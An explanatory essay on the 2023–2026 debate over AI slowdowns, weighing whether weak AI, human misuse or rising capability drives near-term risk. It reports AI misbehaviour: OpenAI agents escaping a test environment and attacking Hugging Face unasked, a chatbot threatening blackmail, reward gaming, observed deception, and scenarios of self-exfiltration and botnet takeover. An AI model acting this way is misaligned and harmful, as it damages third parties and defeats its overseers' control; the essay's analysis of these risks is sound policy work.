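# Whether weak AI, misused AI or more capable AI is the main near-term risk, and what that means for a slowdown

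## The question and the terms it needs

Since at least 2023, researchers, companies and politicians have argued over whether to slow AI development, and much of their disagreement is about where the danger comes from. Some think current AI systems make too many mistakes to be a major threat by themselves. They believe the serious harm comes from people who misuse the systems, and that slower development would do little to stop them. Others think the danger changes as systems become more capable, and that it is now changing fast enough to justify slowing down. The dispute is about near-term risk, meaning harm that could occur within about the next three years. It covers both risk and policy, and people who agree on one often disagree on the other.

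### Pause, slowdown and ban

The best-known early call for a slowdown was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. Developers would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit, and would keep working to make existing systems more accurate and trustworthy.

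By 5 May 2023 the Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The total later passed 31,000. The signatories worried about propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is acting against their wishes.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools that a slowdown would need. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The employees turned to government because no laboratory could risk slowing down alone,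 according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Company heads went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, called for slower growth in what AI models can do. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on 12 September, the day Amodei announced the essay, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined possible US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, noted that Democrats, who have joined calls for an AI bill, take over both houses of Congress in January.

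These proposals differ in kind, and the differences matter for what each could achieve.

- A pause is a temporary halt to training models beyond a set level of capability. The 2023 letter is the standard example.
- A slowdown, or pacing, means continued development at a deliberately reduced rate, for example with required waits and tests between one model and the next.
- A ban prohibits a class of systems with no date on which the prohibition ends.

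A pause stops AI capabilities from rising for a while, a slowdown makes them rise more slowly, and a ban limits how far they can rise. None of the three by itself withdraws models that people already have.

Anthropic distinguished slowing from pausing in June 2026, when it said the world should have the option to "slow or temporarily pause" development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Amodei wants a slowdown but calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable". A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would both permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until federal rules exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

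### Three ways AI causes harm

A failure in use is harm from an AI system that makes mistakes while people rely on it for a legitimate purpose, such as when someone asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take and follows its wrong answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, lists fabricated information, flawed computer code and misleading advice among the failures of current systems. A summary of the report on the legal blog Inside Privacy specifically mentions medical advice.

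Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses AI to cause. For example, a fraudster might copy a young man's voice with an AI tool, then phone his mother and ask her for money. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, includes fraud and extortion with fake audio, images or video among the documented kinds of misuse. Many of the tools are free, need no technical skill and leave the user anonymous.

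The third kind of harm is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not want. In one everyday case, an early version of a leading chatbot sent a user the message "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", which nobody had intended. An older example, described in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), shows how a capable program can be misaligned because its developers rewarded the wrong thing. They trained it to play a boat-racing computer game by rewarding it for points, assuming that this would lead it to win races. It learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished.

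The line between failure in use and misalignment is the hardest of these to draw. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, draws it according to whether there is an adversary. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, where the system causes harm "knowingly", in a very broad sense that includes biases picked up in training. What the paper calls mistakes have no adversary. In its example of a mistake, an AI agent (a model that takes a series of actions with tools to finish a task) runs a power grid, has no information that a line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a blackout. If the agent had registered the likely damage and overloaded the line anyway to meet an output target, the blackout would count as misalignment.

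Real cases can belong to more than one kind. For example, Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to smuggle out a copy of it. They also name another category, structural risks, where harm comes from interactions among many people and systems and no single one is at fault. Those risks are largely separate from the dispute over weak AI and malicious people.

The distinction between misuse and misalignment matters in practice because a remedy for one can worsen the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse of future AI with general intelligence. A system that faithfully does what its user wants will also do so for a user who wants something terrible. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

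### Two meanings of "AI is weak"

People who call AI weak may be making either of two claims. The first is that weakness limits the harm AI can do. A system that loses its way in a long task cannot carry out a complicated cyberattack on its own, let alone evade the people who run it. Shah and colleagues would accept a version of this claim, which they call "inability", as an argument for releasing a model. It holds that the model needs no added safeguards against a particular harm because tests show it lacks the capability to cause that harm.

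Brookings made a sweeping version of this argument in July 2025, finding "not a shred of evidence" that "glitchy" AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician. That claim has held up poorly. Nolan reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's models were writing the large majority of the code added to the company's own codebase. But the same kind of argument can still be made with other examples, since there is always some harm that current systems are too weak to cause.

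The other claim is that weak AI causes harm because people rely on systems that make mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports this claim. It says that current techniques reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require, and that AI agents increase the risk because people have less opportunity to intervene before damage occurs.

Both claims may be true of the same model, but they support opposite policies. If a model's weakness protects people, each improvement removes some of that protection, which is on its face a reason to slow down. If its weakness leads to harmful mistakes, improving the model should help reduce the harm. Shah and colleagues list better capabilities as one of four main remedies for mistakes, along with keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions automatically and releasing it in stages. A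 slowdown that held back such improvements would leave people relying on worse systems for longer.

"Weak" also does not distinguish between capability, which is what a system can do at its best, and reliability, which is how consistently it does it. A model that solves a hard programming problem once in ten attempts is capable of solving it but unreliable. It is good enough for someone who can test all ten answers, but useless to someone who has to trust the first one.

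### A formula for harm

A simple formula helps to say what a slowdown would have to change. For each kind of harm,

expected harm = N × p × D × s

where N is the number of uses or attempts, p is the chance that each one goes wrong, D is the average damage when one does, and s is the share that defences fail to stop. In misuse, "goes wrong" means that the attempt works as the attacker hoped, unless a defence steps in.

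In an example of the copied-voice fraud with invented figures, fraudsters make 10,000 calls in a year, so N is 10,000. One call in 100 convinces the person who answers, so p is 0.01 and 100 people try to send money. Each tries to send $5,000, so D is $5,000 and the total at stake is $500,000. Banks block half of the transfers, so s is 0.5 and the final loss is $250,000. If banks blocked nine transfers in ten, the loss would fall to $50,000 even if the voice-copying tools stayed just as good.

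The same arithmetic works for the other kinds of harm, again with invented figures:

| Kind of harm | N | p | D | s | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure in use: medical questions to a chatbot | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $500 | 0.2 | $100,000 |
| Misuse: fraud with a copied voice | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | $5,000 | 0.5 | $250,000 |
| Misalignment: agents that take forbidden steps | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $20,000 | 0.3 | $60,000 |

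A more capable model can raise some of these factors and lower others. Suppose a better chatbot halves the rate of bad medical answers, and people trust it enough to ask three times as many questions. The expected harm then rises from $100,000 to $150,000, even though each answer is safer. In fraud, a better model may raise p directly by making the voice more convincing.

AI did not cause all the harm in the fraud row either. If the same callers would have convinced one person in 200 without the tool, they would have taken $125,000 anyway, and the tool accounts for the other half. This difference is called uplift, which is the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from having AI, compared with the other means available.

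*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) breaks risk down in a similar way. It models nine kinds of cyberattack using the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Murray and colleagues first estimated the risk with little or no AI, then estimated how AI would change each factor. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised the total risk, and no single factor accounted for most of the rise. The estimates came from a few cybersecurity experts and from language models imitating experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact values. Their models include the effect of defences in the chance of success. Treating defences as a separate factor is useful here because society can improve them whatever happens to AI.

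The formula gives an average, so it treats a yearly 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster as equal to 20,000 frauds of $5,000 each a year. Both come to $100 million a year, but a country can absorb the frauds. The formula also works best when the cases are independent, but thousands of copies of one model may fail in the same way on the same day.

### The argument against a slowdown

The argument that starts from the weakness of AI runs as follows.

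1. Present AI systems are too unreliable to be a major threat by themselves.
2. Most serious harm from AI now comes from people who use it to do harm.
3. Slowing the growth of capability would do little about either the unreliable systems or the people.
4. So the case for a slowdown is weak.

The first two statements describe present risk. The last is about policy and does not follow from them alone. A slowdown mainly affects models that nobody has trained yet, so the argument also needs the premise that systems will stay too unreliable to be a major threat throughout the slowdown.

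It also needs a premise about tools. A person can be to blame for a fraud whether or not a better model would have helped them commit more. If it would have, slower progress limits misuse even though people cause it. The third statement contradicts this, and it needs separate evidence about how N, p, D and s change with capability.

The word "now" also matters, because a tally of past harm can be accurate and still miss a rare disaster that has not yet happened. Many supporters of a slowdown worry about that sort of event. Even a correct account of every risk would leave open what downsides a slowdown has and whether another measure would bring the same benefits with fewer of them. A slowdown with small benefits could be worth having if it had almost no downsides.

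People who see current AI as limited have disagreed about whether to pause its development. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks current methods need help from an older, symbolic approach to AI before they can reach general intelligence, and he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Amodei has argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too limited to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Brookings held that threatening systems were a long way off, but in the same piece called it extremely risky to develop generally intelligent AI before researchers had made progress on misalignment.

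## The view that weak systems and human misuse are the main danger

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who worked together at Princeton, have made the most detailed case that the danger of AI comes from how people use it. They replied to the pause letter within days, in a newsletter post titled *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023). They agreed with the signatories that misinformation, lost work and safety were among the main risks, but thought the letter described a speculative future version of each problem and ignored one that was already hurting people. They also thought that containment, an idea borrowed from nuclear weapons, suited AI badly and would help the companies that the signatories wanted to restrain.

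Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in December 2024 with a WIRED essay titled *Worry About Misuse of AI, Not Superintelligence*. Altman then expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most tasks, around 2027 or 2028, and Musk expected it sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that experts had been calling human-level AI imminent for more than 50 years, and the methods those experts had in mind could never have produced it. They did not think bigger chatbots would produce it either. They thought advanced AI deserved study as a long-term worry, but that the risks of 2025 would come from people misusing AI.

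Some of their examples involve people who trusted AI too much. Lawyers in British Columbia, New York and Colorado gave courts citations to cases a chatbot had made up. Other people used AI to deceive or humiliate. One used a Microsoft tool to make sexually explicit fake images of Taylor Swift, misspelling her name to get past its filter. Powerful people could also dismiss real evidence as fake, as Tesla tried to do in 2023 when it argued that a 2016 video of Musk might be a deepfake. Some tools were unfit for their job. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to look for welfare fraud and wrongly accused thousands of parents, often demanding tens of thousands of euros from them, and the prime minister and his whole cabinet resigned over it.

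Narayanan and Kapoor called the lawyers' mistakes unintentional misuse. But neither the lawyers nor the tax officials meant to do harm, so these were failures in use rather than misuse, and more reliable software might have prevented some of them. The forecast covered only one year, so it could be right even if the danger in 2027 is very different.

### Slow adoption as a protection

Their best-known work depends much less on AI being weak. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that AI capabilities would probably keep increasing indefinitely, but doubted that capability leads quickly to power, meaning the ability to change the world. They called AI normal in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which transform society, but over decades and with people in control.

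The argument starts with the steps between a discovery and its effects. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies build products on it. People and organisations then have to rearrange their work around those products, which can take a very long time. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures. Factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines. By August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but this use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

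Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They had examined about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behavior, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection, and most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is that complicated models are hard to test. The hospital software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who does not yet suspect sepsis.

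Regulators slow adoption further, and rushing can hurt a company. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was the most cautious and had the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety explains much of why these companies fared differently.

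They expect N, in the formula N × p × D × s, to stay small wherever D is large until developers have shown that p is low. If so, faster invention need not cause more harm. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from deploying it, so the speed of progress in methods is "not directly relevant" to its impacts. Anyone who accepts this has good reason to regulate how people use models, but little reason to slow the training of new ones.

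They allowed for exceptions. Competition might push companies to deploy unsafe systems, although they expected regulators to handle that industry by industry, as regulators once did with steamboats and meatpacking. A company might also be so large that its accident harms everyone, for example if one AI agent ran almost every consumer device and destroyed the data on them. They left military AI out of the analysis, partly because it involves classified capabilities.

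However, the sepsis tool is an awkward example for their argument, because hospitals were already using it when it failed. The Dutch tax authority did not wait for proof of reliability either, and its case suggests that even a crude system can do great damage when the people who choose it do not suffer the consequences of its errors. Narayanan and Kapoor see part of this problem, pointing out that market pressure has done little to make social media safer because it is so hard to trace a particular harm to a particular product. So slow adoption should protect people best where accidents are visible and the operator pays for them, as with cars and aircraft. It does much less to protect parents from false accusations by a tax office.

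### Misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor base their account of misuse on the fact that a model often has no information about what its work is for. Suppose a criminal wants to trick employees of a large company into giving away their passwords. The criminal can use AI to search social media for personal details, pick out likely targets and write each of them a persuasive email. A marketing department might ask for the same things. Only the attacker's own code connects the steps, and the model has no access to that code.

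Training a model to refuse harmful requests will therefore tend either to block honest users or to miss determined attackers, although Narayanan and Kapoor grant that it deters casual ones. They want most of the defence to be outside the model. They would counter fraudulent email with filters, browsers that block malicious sites and staff training, and biological weapons with checks when somebody tries to obtain the materials. All of these measures lower s, the share of attacks that get through, and they also work against attackers who don't use AI.

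Capable AI helps defenders too. Google's fuzzing tools, which feed software strange inputs to see what breaks, find possible security flaws more effectively now that Google has added language models to them. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restricting AI could backfire, because motivated attackers would train their own tools while defenders went without. This is plausible for a hostile government, but a small gang could not afford to train a frontier model and would have to wait until it could steal one or download something similar.

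Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research may be able to show that. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. The chance of a nuclear war in the next decade is different, because more observation is unlikely to settle it.

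Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism again rests on how organisations adopt technology. In a famous thought experiment, an AI system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do so. They reply that a system would have to prove itself in many smaller jobs before anyone gave it that much authority. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, for example, its owner would shut it down.

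A system that behaves well until it has power and then turns harmful is harder to deal with. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They treat it as an important engineering problem and note that developers can examine a model's internals and that advances in AI also make deception easier to detect.

But a risk can be speculative in this sense without being small. Astronomers had good reason to keep watching the asteroid YR4 while its estimated chance of impact was 2%. And a trial period in minor jobs protects people only if a system's behaviour in those jobs predicts its behaviour in major ones, and a deceptive system's behaviour would not.

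### Gates on capable AI in criminal hands

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and chair of the Gates Foundation, also thinks that people are the present danger, but his reason is that AI is already strong. In his essay *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, published on 26 August 2026, he wrote that AI would be either a great equaliser or the worst source of injustice. In *Guest essay*, a shortened version of the same text, he wrote that people underestimate AI models partly because the models make mistakes. It is hard to imagine a machine replacing human thought, he explained, when it recently could not solve a simple Sudoku. But he added that researchers were quickly making AI more reliable with models that check their own work, and that AI would soon be substantially better than people at many tasks.

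Gates expects AI to help criminals, including those with very little skill. The best cybersecurity experts he knows fear the next few years, because attackers are gaining abilities faster than defenders can repair weaknesses. A model that finds a flaw for a company to fix can also help a criminal exploit it.

Gates became blunter over the autumn. "The most dangerous thing right now is people with bad intent using AI," he said on NBC on 27 September, according to Financial Express' *Bill Gates warns of ‘billion deaths’*. On a New York Times podcast, he called AI the most dangerous thing that humans have ever gone near. International Business Times' *Bill Gates Calls AI Self-Regulation 'Insane'* (2026) reported that he also argued on the podcast that small groups with the latest tools can now design new pathogens, which once took the resources of a state.

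Gates made his clearest forecast on CNN on 11 October. He said that over the following year, people with bad intentions using the latest models without safeguards would cause "a lot of negative surprises", mostly through cyberattacks. He expected attackers to extort money, or to cause a disruption and profit from its effect on the stock market. He said the danger of AI getting out of control was "years away in terms of the big impact". International Business Times' *Gates Warns That AI Cyberattacks Will Bring "a Lot of Negative Surprises"* noted that he named no company, vulnerability or date. The forecast runs to October 2027, but it is too vague to be clearly proved wrong.

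Gates has sometimes described loss of control as a nearer danger. Slashdot's *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development* (2026) quotes his August essay's warning that more powerful models could begin to act against human interests and that "we could lose control". That month he also told GeekWire, a technology news site, that the industry was crossing all the danger thresholds it had once set itself, including loss of control. In September he said in NPR's *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* (2026) that AI might come under the control of bad people or of no one. His statements are consistent if he means that early signs are visible now and the worst effects will come later. But "years away" could still mean two or three years, which would make loss of control a near-term risk.

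Gates's version of this view supports the case against a slowdown less than it may seem to. He ties the danger to the latest models, so he is in effect arguing that better AI makes misuse worse. If attackers are gaining faster than defenders can make repairs, slower progress would give defenders time, though it would not stop a criminal who already has a capable model.

### Critics who blame the companies

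Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, rejects the idea that superintelligence is near but still wants the government to intervene. He wrote *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) after several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport thinks nobody knows how to build a machine too capable for people to control, or whether one is possible. He dismisses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones, as a story that futurists have told since the 1960s. He gives little technical argument for this beyond saying that larger language models will not be nearly enough.

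Newport's concern is how companies behave when they believe in superintelligence. His example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026. By his account, OpenAI took a common technology, which millions of programmers use with few problems, and added dangerous features to it. It then removed restrictions and ran many copies in a poorly contained environment, because it badly wanted progress on a hacking test. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will stay on the road long enough to win a navigation contest. He expects more harm of this kind, "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and considers all of it avoidable.

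In a comment on the article, one reader objected that companies have to test what their agents can do unsupervised, because criminals and governments will use the same abilities. That is a fair reason to run such tests, but not a reason to secure them badly.

In March 2023, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply to the pause letter, which had cited their 2021 paper. In that paper they had coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models, which in their view string together likely words without understanding them. They complained that the letter dwelt on hypothetical future dangers and passed over harms already happening, such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed those harms on the people and companies that deploy automated systems, and asked for rules that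 would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

### Agreement about risk, disagreement about policy

These writers all hold people responsible for the serious harm AI does now, and none treats loss of control as the most urgent problem. But they disagree about a slowdown.

| Who | Main source of harm now | View of loss of control | View of slowing AI development |
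|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | People and organisations using AI for their own ends | Speculative | Wrong target; regulate use and strengthen defences |
| Gates | Criminals and terrorists with the latest models | Real, but years away | Desirable worldwide, but unlikely to happen |
| Newport | Reckless experiments by a few companies | Nobody knows how to build such a machine | Restrain OpenAI and Anthropic, and let other AI research go on |
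| Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell | Companies that build and deploy AI | Hypothetical | Regulate the companies instead of pausing |

Part of the disagreement is about who is to blame. Gates is concerned about criminals, who will ignore any promise AI companies make to behave better, so he wants safeguards and monitoring in the models themselves. Newport blames developers, and restraining them deals with that problem directly. He would accept a slowdown at two companies because he thinks many of the most impressive AI systems, such as those that drive cars or study proteins, have little to do with large language models. Newport thinks superintelligence is a fantasy, but he still wants to slow down the companies pursuing it.

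Gates's position is harder to determine. El Cronista's *Bill Gates, Microsoft Co-Founder* (2026) quotes his August essay, in which he said he would "likely support" a credible plan for slowing AI worldwide. Gulf News' *Bill Gates warns AI could destroy jobs within a decade* (2026) reported that he did not expect such a plan because geopolitical and economic incentives against it were so strong. A month later, according to Financial Express, he said on NBC that he would not support slowing AI development. That report only paraphrases him, and it may have mistaken doubt that a slowdown could work for opposition to one. In December he wrote to Congress that the benefits and problems of AI would be "a lot easier" to manage if the technology were advancing more slowly, according to Asianet Newsable's *Bill Gates Urges US Congress to Prioritize AI Action and Safety* (2026). Most likely, Gates would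 welcome a slowdown but has stopped hoping for one.

Gates's alternative proposals include some slowing of another kind. He wants developers to share safety evaluations with the government before they release advanced models, and the evaluations would have to cover biological risks, cyber risks and loss of control. In the August essay, he also proposed taxing robots and AI tokens (the small units of text that models process) and reserving some jobs for people. He thinks the tax would slightly slow the replacement of workers. It would affect how fast employers adopt AI, but developers could still train more capable models.

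Gulf News reported that Gates acknowledged keeping deep financial ties to technology companies, with the investment profits going to his foundation. These ties seem unlikely to explain his views, since he is asking for regulation and new taxes on AI.

### The restatement of November 2026

By late 2026, proponents of the "normal technology" view had given up much of what remained of their claim that AI is weak. On 10 November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, STABL, and described advanced AI as a transformative technology. They expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had said that recursive self-improvement was perhaps possible, but that a gradual increase in automation was more likely. Measuring progress towards recursive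 self-improvement is now the first item on STABL's research agenda. The three still see a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended work such as AI research, where expert reviewers had rejected the papers that AI agents produced.

Kapoor and colleagues still expect people and organisations to set the pace at which AI changes society. They sort other views by whether they take seriously both the technology's potential and the obstacles that people and organisations present. They think many heads of AI companies recognise the potential but neglect the obstacles, for instance when predicting a century of progress in a few years. They are surprised that some of the industry's strongest critics do the same by focusing on slowing improvements in capability as the main way to keep society safe. On this account, both the companies and the supporters of a slowdown overestimate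 the effect of capability by itself.

In the opposite corner they put people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and who often work to limit the adoption of AI. They write that "slowing the pace of change can buy valuable time to shape technology's impacts," but they object when protecting the status quo becomes an end in itself. Their example is the resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. The remark about buying time concerns limits on adoption, so it should not be read as support for slower training of frontier models.

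Still, the reason behind it seems to apply to training as well. Kapoor and colleagues believe that institutions need serious reform and that most change slowly. If so, a slower rise in capability would give institutions more time to reform before more powerful models arrive. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that society has to prepare for capable models anyway, because they expect such models to keep arriving. That is a reason not to rely on a slowdown, but someone could accept it and still want one. They favour using many kinds of defence at once, centred on resilience (society's ability to absorb harm and recover), with alignment as one defence among several.

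### Objections to the "normal technology" view

In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, published in December 2026, Gates called the analogy between AI and personal computers or the internet totally misleading. He argued that AI could spread much faster than the personal computer because it adapts to its users, runs on hardware they already own, understands ordinary language and doesn't require an employer to rebuild the factory.

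Narayanan and Kapoor had answered much of this in 2025. A company can make software available to billions of people in a day, but people still need time to change their habits and to learn what can go wrong. The low share of working hours spent using AI supports them, though that figure dates from August 2024. Gates expects AI to bring change much faster than electricity did. According to Gulf News, his August essay predicted that AI would disrupt law, medicine and manufacturing within roughly a decade, so some of the disruption could come in the next three years.

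Narayanan and Kapoor's answer works for hospitals and law firms but works badly for criminals, who can try a new tool without approval from a regulator or committee. It also exposes a weakness in the plan to put the main defences outside the model, because the banks, hospitals and water companies that would have to install those defences are organisations that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to change slowly. If attackers adopt AI in months and defenders take years, slow adoption makes misuse worse. This is probably the most serious difficulty for their view, because it follows from their own premises.

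Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use AI to search their own systems and repair flaws before an attacker finds them. In their view, powerful tools often give defenders the advantage. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were describing resilience as the most neglected part of the response to AI. This means that the protection they rely on most is not yet in place.

In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models harmed another company while OpenAI was still testing them, before any customer had to decide whether to trust them. This raises a different problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who locate the risk mainly in deployment and expect a system to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with major ones. They had considered that an agent might escape and copy itself, and they answered that stronger cybersecurity would protect against misaligned systems as well as against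 criminals. That may be right, but regulators who watched only how customers use AI would have missed this danger because it arose during development.

*AI as Normal Technology* describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome, and does not try to put probabilities on the others. Many supporters of a slowdown would accept that the median outcome is tolerable, but they worry about the worst few per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that help society deal with whatever happens over weighing policies by the estimated probability of catastrophe, though they call that approach tempting. They warn that drastic steps against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, for example by concentrating it in a few companies.

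They admit that the opposite mistake is possible too. Encouraging open-source AI would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, they wrote, but it could release a superintelligence that nobody controls if they are wrong. The choice between the two policies therefore depends partly on how likely their view is to be wrong, which they have not estimated.

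## The view that growing capability changes the danger

Dario Amodei thinks the argument from weakness was right in 2023 and is wrong now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and "were not capable of significant deception, manipulation, cheating, or cyberattacks". He compared learning about dangerous AI from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

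His main objection in 2023 was that nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. Many people who feared an AI catastrophe felt much the same about a short pause. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the organisers of a 2023 debate among such people could find nobody to argue for the six months the pause letter had requested. Most participants thought companies would need longer than that to prepare their next big model anyway.

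By September 2026 Amodei thought both halves of the old argument had failed, because models could now do serious damage and were capable enough to be worth studying as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. He believed an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spent it on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the other uses he had in mind for that time: running AI companies more carefully, testing models for longer, and studying what happens inside them (interpretability).

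Amodei had changed his mind over the summer for two reasons. AI was advancing drastically faster, mainly, he thought, because AI was helping to build its successors. And in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei accepted that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried about a group of agents that was just as misaligned and more capable. In the formula N × p × D × s, the chance that something goes wrong could stay the same while the damage grows enormously.

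He also worried that in 6–12 months such a group could be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller) and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He published the essay on 12 September 2026, so his forecast covers 12 March to 12 September 2027.

The forecast concerns what agents could do, so a summer without major attacks in 2027 would not refute it. A fairer test would put the best models of that time in a sealed copy of ordinary networks and see whether they could break into large numbers of well-maintained computers and keep control of them while defenders tried to remove the models. If the models fall far short of that in September 2027, Amodei was wrong about the pace.

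### The threshold argument

Amodei does not set out his reasoning as a list, but it comes to this:

1. AI capability is rising quickly.
2. Some serious harms become possible only when capability passes a certain level.
3. Making systems safe at that level takes time, perhaps more time than reaching it.
4. Clear evidence of the danger may come too late for anyone to act on it.
5. So developers should slow down before they reach that level.

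The argument's premises are all empirical claims. Its conclusion also depends on the downsides of a slowdown and on whether developers would keep to it.

Few people in this dispute deny that capability is rising quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect rapid gains. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei noted that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that if development continues on its current path, the next few years will probably bring jumps at least as large as the recent ones.

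#### Whether harms have thresholds

The best evidence that abilities arrive at particular levels comes from perplexity figures that OpenAI released in November 2026. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. The table gives the levels in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* and the corresponding perplexities, assuming, as is usual, that the logarithms are natural.

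| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Make good use of written step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below about 2.2 | Transformative work in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answer long-standing open problems in mathematics, one after another |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects new abilities |

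Pachocki stressed that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear where, and OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, said nobody had predicted it.

Still, the table makes progress look neater than it was. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same perplexity score, though they came almost three years apart. Almost all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't capture, so a developer who tracked only perplexity would have missed that progress.

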